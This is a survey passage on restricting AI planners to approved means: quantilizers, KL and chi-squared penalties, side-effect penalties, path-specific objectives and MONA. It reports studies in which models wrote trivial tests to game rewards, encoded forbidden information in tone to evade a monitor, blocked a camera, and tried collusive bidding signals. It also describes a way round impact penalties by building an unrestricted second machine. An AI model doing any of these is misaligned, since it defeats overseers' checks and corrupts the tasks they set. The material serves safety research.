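In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on language models with built-in quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think mechanistic anomaly detection may already suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances before high-stakes use.

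*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when a small set of trusted examples accounts poorly for a model's output. The researchers tested it mainly on image models with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in training. Across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, their method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, against 0.83 for the next best. However, a planted trigger is a cruder departure from normal than a planner that finds a new route to its usual reward.

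It would also help to know whether the fault is in the camera or the vault. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes the two by how far the effects spread. A faulty camera changes only the picture, whereas the loss of the diamond also changes whatever depends on it, such as the weight on its stand. The paper's model treats the two kinds of fault as independent, which is reasonable for accidents but not for a planner that covers the lens because it is leaving the diamond unguarded.

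An anomaly detector will also raise many false alarms if planners often find good means that nobody expected. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans, 10 tamper with the sign and 200 achieve the goal honestly by an unfamiliar mechanism, and that the detector flags 95% of both groups. It will flag about 200 plans, of which only one in 21 involves tampering. If only 10 of the honest plans were unfamiliar, half of the flagged plans would involve tampering. The truer the strong thesis is, the more of a planner's best work the detector will flag for human review, and the reviewer may not understand the mechanism either.

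## Restricting a planner to approved means, 2015–2026

A designer who can't review every unfamiliar plan could forbid them all. She then specifies the means as well as the end, so she depends less on having a perfect measure of success. But she needs a description of what the planner is allowed to do. Researchers have tried to get this description from written lists, records of human behaviour, causal diagrams and the judgement of an overseer.

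### Blacklists and whitelists

A blacklist permits everything except the listed means, so the planner may use any harmful means the designer left off. A whitelist permits only the listed means, and if the designer leaves off a good one, the planner does the job less well or not at all.

A blacklist is safe only if it includes every harmful means the planner could find. In practice, designers extend it after each bad surprise, like the programmers whose AI moved from heroin to cocaine. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this patching in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a new training method. They say it assumes that someone will notice the bad behaviour, and that the designers can find a repair that doesn't break the system, switch off the old version, and do all this before the behaviour causes serious damage. They think patching is usually reasonable for current systems, but doubt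 that these conditions will always hold for later ones.

Arbital recommends whitelists for this reason. How much a planner loses under a whitelist depends on how useful the unlisted means are. A whitelist of ways to raise bread would restrict a baker very little, but a whitelist of light sources written in 1780 would have ruled out the electric lamp.

A whitelist of individual actions also restricts a planner less than it seems to. Suppose an office assistant is allowed to open files and send emails, both of which the designer had good reason to approve. It can then open the salary file and email it to the whole staff.

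The approved actions can also have effects that nobody listed, as when the robot's push pulls over a lamp. An agent that is allowed to edit files but not delete them can still replace a file's contents with a blank page. Farquhar and colleagues say that limiting actions works in fairly well-understood settings, where designers know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any particular outcome.

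Designers could approve kinds of strategy instead of single actions. A person or program would then have to decide whether each new plan belongs to an approved kind, for example, whether sending a salary file counts as "routine correspondence". Arbital recommends conservative categories. Excluding doubtful cases makes the planner safer but also rules out more good plans.

### Sampling from the best human plans

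In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer*, which uses human behaviour in place of a written list of approved means. It starts from a trusted distribution D over plans, such as the probability that a person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by their score U and keeps plans from the top down until their probabilities under D add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of what a person might do.

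The kept plans have a total probability of q under D, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. A kept plan *a* therefore has probability D(a)/q, and a rejected plan has probability 0. (A plan on the boundary gets something in between.) For every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Suppose one human guard in a billion would hang a photograph in front of the camera on the diamond vault. A planner that maximises the chance that the camera shows the right picture would always hang the photograph, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most 10^−9/0.01 = 10^−7.

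The same reasoning limits harm. If c(a) is the harm that plan *a* does, and no plan does less than zero harm, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm from relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that from relying on D. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm has a higher expected score. Designers don't need to know which plans are harmful or why, so the bound, unlike a blacklist, covers means they never thought of.

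The bound does not protect against harmful actions that people take fairly often, because a plan with probability 1% under D can reach 100% at q = 0.01. Risk also grows with the number of decisions. A system that makes ten million choices a day, each with a 10^−7 chance of disaster, would cause about one disaster a day on average.

Plans with several steps are worse still if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and a person would take each step 1% of the time. A person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. The quantilizer's probability of taking each step can be as high as 0.01/0.01 = 1, so it may complete the plan every time. The designers could make it choose among whole plans instead, but then they would need to know how likely people are to choose each one.

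A quantilizer is also unlikely to use good plans that people rarely choose. If DeepMind's estimate for AlphaGo's move 37 was right, a person would play it once in 10,000 games that reached that position, and a 0.01-quantilizer would play it at most once in 100.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers scores that omit good effects as well as bad ones. He writes true performance as U + I, where U is the score and I is everything it omits. If I is never above zero and averages at least −k over human behaviour, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. If I can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee. In that case, human behaviour may do well on average because large unscored benefits cancel large unscored harms, and choosing by U may keep the harms and lose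 the benefits.

Carey also trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three games with flawed scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. With the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, they also did clearly better than plain imitation, but in the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments are stronger evidence that quantilizing prevents exploits than that it improves on imitation.

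### Staying close to a reference

Developers of language models commonly use a looser restriction, the penalty for moving away from a reference, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where β is the reference policy and π is the new one.

A quantilizer caps the ratio π(a)/β(a) for every plan, while a KL limit restricts only the average of the ratio's logarithm, so a KL limit can let a rare plan become far more likely. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. A planner allowed the same divergence under a KL limit could raise the probability of placing the photograph over the lens from one in a billion to about one in four.

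Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when very large errors in the reward are not rare enough. For example, suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds *x* is 1/x². A planner that raises this chance to 10/x adds at least about 10 to its average score, whatever *x* is. The KL divergence needed is about 0.01 if *x* is 10,000, but only about 0.00015 if *x* is a million. The planner can therefore raise its average reward by any amount for almost no penalty, without its answers becoming any better.

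Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores from two public reward models. Most of the evidence suggested that very large errors were rare enough for a KL penalty to allow real improvement, provided the errors are also unrelated to the quality of the answers. They doubt that the errors are unrelated, and they warn that future rewards may have more extreme errors.

The reference often imitates people, because it learned to predict what they write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an imitation may permit things those people would never do. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful predictor can't rule much out, so it has to give some probability to actions those people would refuse to take. A planner can then take those actions for a small penalty.

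Cohen and colleagues' proof considers an idealised predictor that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some new event happens and afterwards do whatever maximises the planner's reward. Until the event, this fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people always act normally. If its description is 30 bits longer, it gets about 2^−30 as much weight. A planner that waits for the event and then maximises its reward therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about 30 bits over its whole lifetime. More human data doesn't change that figure. It only makes simple events less likely to be new, and they prove that this helps extremely slowly.

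They tested the idea by training a language model with Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They think current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose a reference that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory, but they had no practical version to test.

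Small changes to many actions can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* describes an agent that gives insulin to a simulated patient and is rewarded for reducing the cost of the insulin. If it gives slightly less than the reference policy at each dose, its actions stay close to the reference while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore compare how often the agent and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there. They use the χ² divergence, which penalises states and actions that are rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does.

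They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the reference's ordinary behaviour. If gains are measured in standard deviations of that behaviour, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the planner achieves the same proxy gain with a χ² of 25, the bound falls to −1.25, so the true reward may have gone down. The bound holds only if the planner avoids every state and action that the reference never reaches, which rules out any means that depends on such a state, however good that means is.

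The restriction prevented the worst behaviour in the simulators. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no restriction | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, close in actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, close in states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
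| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and diabetes simulators, the χ² restriction allowed more than 80% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. In the epidemic simulator it allowed about 11%, and the best variant tested allowed only 21%, presumably because the good epidemic policies were too unlike the reference. The results slightly overstate how well the restrictions would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each one using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy wouldn't have. But the χ² restriction worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

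### Penalties on side effects

A designer could instead penalise unwanted consequences without listing their causes. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure how many situations an agent has put out of reach. Let R(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from situation s to situation x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average, over all situations x, of

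max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)),

where s is the current situation and b is a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. Suppose a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. If these make up half of all situations and were all easy to reach before, the penalty is ½. Moving a chair costs almost nothing, because the robot can move it back. The designer doesn't have to mention vases or say how one might break.

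*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes penalizing an agent for changes in what it could achieve. The agent is given a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the method compares how well it could pursue each one after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty grows with these differences, whether the agent becomes more or less able to pursue the goals. An agent that seized a building's power supply could pursue many goals better, so it would receive a large penalty even if it broke nothing. The method therefore discourages the pursuit of resources that Bostrom predicted, whatever means the agent uses.

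Both methods depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent has a reason to stop changes unrelated to it, such as a person eating lunch. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, and any departure from that world is penalized, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted.

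Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but creates another. If an agent opens a window, the wind may break the vase ten minutes later. A penalty that covers only immediate effects misses this. Once the window is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Designers can simulate delayed effects, but only those their model includes.

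Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out a way around penalties on an agent's own abilities. The agent can build a second machine to pursue its goal and limit its own powers to compensate. Its measured ability stays the same while the second machine acts without restriction. The designers had listed no causes, but they had assumed that any dangerous change would show up in the agent's own abilities.

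These penalties also rule out good solutions with large effects. A cure for malaria would change what millions of people could do, and neither formula distinguishes that change from a disaster of the same size.

### Forbidding a causal route

Sometimes designers know which part of the world a planner should leave alone but can't list the ways to interfere with it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such parts "delicate" in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their planner gets no credit for any benefit that passes through one.

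Consider a program that recommends news articles and earns reward for clicks. It can offer articles that suit its readers' opinions, or it can make the readers angrier so that they click more. The designers treat the readers' opinions as delicate. They calculate how many clicks each plan would get if opinions stayed as they would have been under some harmless baseline plan. With invented figures:

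| Plan | Clicks with opinions as the plan leaves them | Clicks with opinions held at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suit existing interests | 60 | 60 |
| Make readers angrier | 80 | 50 |

An ordinary planner chooses the second plan, and a path-specific planner chooses the first. The path-specific planner has no reason to anger readers by any method, including one its designers never imagined, because the extra 30 clicks all come from changing readers' opinions, and it does not count clicks gained that way.

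The calculation relies on the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering, and it is wrong if the diagram is missing an arrow. Suppose the program can also get more clicks by keeping readers awake at night. If nobody drew sleep in the diagram or marked it as delicate, the planner still gets credit for those clicks. The designers therefore need a complete list of what is delicate, even though they no longer have to list the ways to change opinions.

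Removing the planner's incentive to influence readers doesn't stop it from influencing them. Articles that suit readers' existing interests might make them angrier too, and the planner would have no reason to avoid that. The planner also gets no credit for changing opinions in good ways, such as by correcting a reader's false belief about a medicine.

### Rewarding only steps an overseer can endorse

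In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. A planner can therefore learn an odd first step because of what it makes possible later, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the credit for later rewards. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not base that forecast on what happened afterwards.

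The planner can still follow long plans, but its approved means are limited to steps that look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by misleading the overseer.

They tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model rewards tests that are valid and correct but ignores whether they cover the problem. This reward has a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing the tests. Suppose the model can pass 60% of thorough tests and all of a set of trivial ones, and both sets are correct:

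| Tests written | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The figures for passing are invented, but the ordinary agents did learn to write trivial tests. Across ten runs of each method, they earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but the MONA agents got no extra credit for them. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

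The second setting involves loan applications. The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matches the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality matches it every time. Ordinary agents scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. They had learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten application. They described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having an "extremely low margin". The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it made no difference to their decisions.

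Farquhar and colleagues present this as an agent learning to evade a monitor, but one of their experiments weakens that interpretation. They reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so it encouraged the model to mention nationality, yet the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty caused it.

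In the third setting, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of its two boxes, it can push both into the hole, which increases its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents did not. However, the approval scores came from a policy that already behaved as the researchers wanted. This made the setting easier than most real tasks, where the overseer would have to recognise good steps without knowing the whole solution. With less accurate scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but the researchers could still find a planning distance at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

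They also built an auction game to see whether ordinary training would teach two bidders to collude, but the collusion never lasted, so the game couldn't test MONA. The bidders did try some inventive signals. One bidder opened at 0.0001 when it could afford more than usual that round and at 0.01 when it could afford less.

The overseer must make an actual forecast. In the loan setting, the researchers tried approving each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary, because the copy responded to the tone. An overseer who uses a prediction market to make the forecast risks the same result. Traders who noticed the hidden code would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for their bets.

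MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming setting, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than its overseer.

MONA's other drawback is that it rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues say that learning AlphaGo's move 37 with MONA would be difficult, if not impossible. Agents trained with MONA can still improve on people to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval scores correctly predict how well the expert would do after each action. In the programming setting, MONA also beat ordinary training at the real task. But where the measure of success is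 reliable, as in Go, the restriction rules out good plans and brings little benefit.

### Instructions and permission to give up

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm these systems can do is still limited. Developers can restrict today's language-model agents more easily by telling them what not to do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested such prohibitions, written as blacklists in ordinary language, and found that they reduced gaming without eliminating it.

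The same researchers also gave the models permission to give up in the three settings where no honest solution existed. In the data-entry setting, they told the model to skip any task it could not solve. Gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. In the two programming settings, they told the model to run a "bailout" command if it could not solve the problem, but this worked less well. Across all three settings, gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models and stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

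Permission to give up adds one acceptable means to the list, and to add it the designer only has to foresee that the task might be impossible, not how a model might exploit it. The permission probably works best when the model can detect that it is stuck. A missing task description is obvious, but a model given a faulty test can treat the test's wrong answer as another requirement and write code to produce it. Nobody could have solved these tasks honestly, so the experiment doesn't measure the permission's likely drawback, which is that models may abandon difficult tasks they could have finished.
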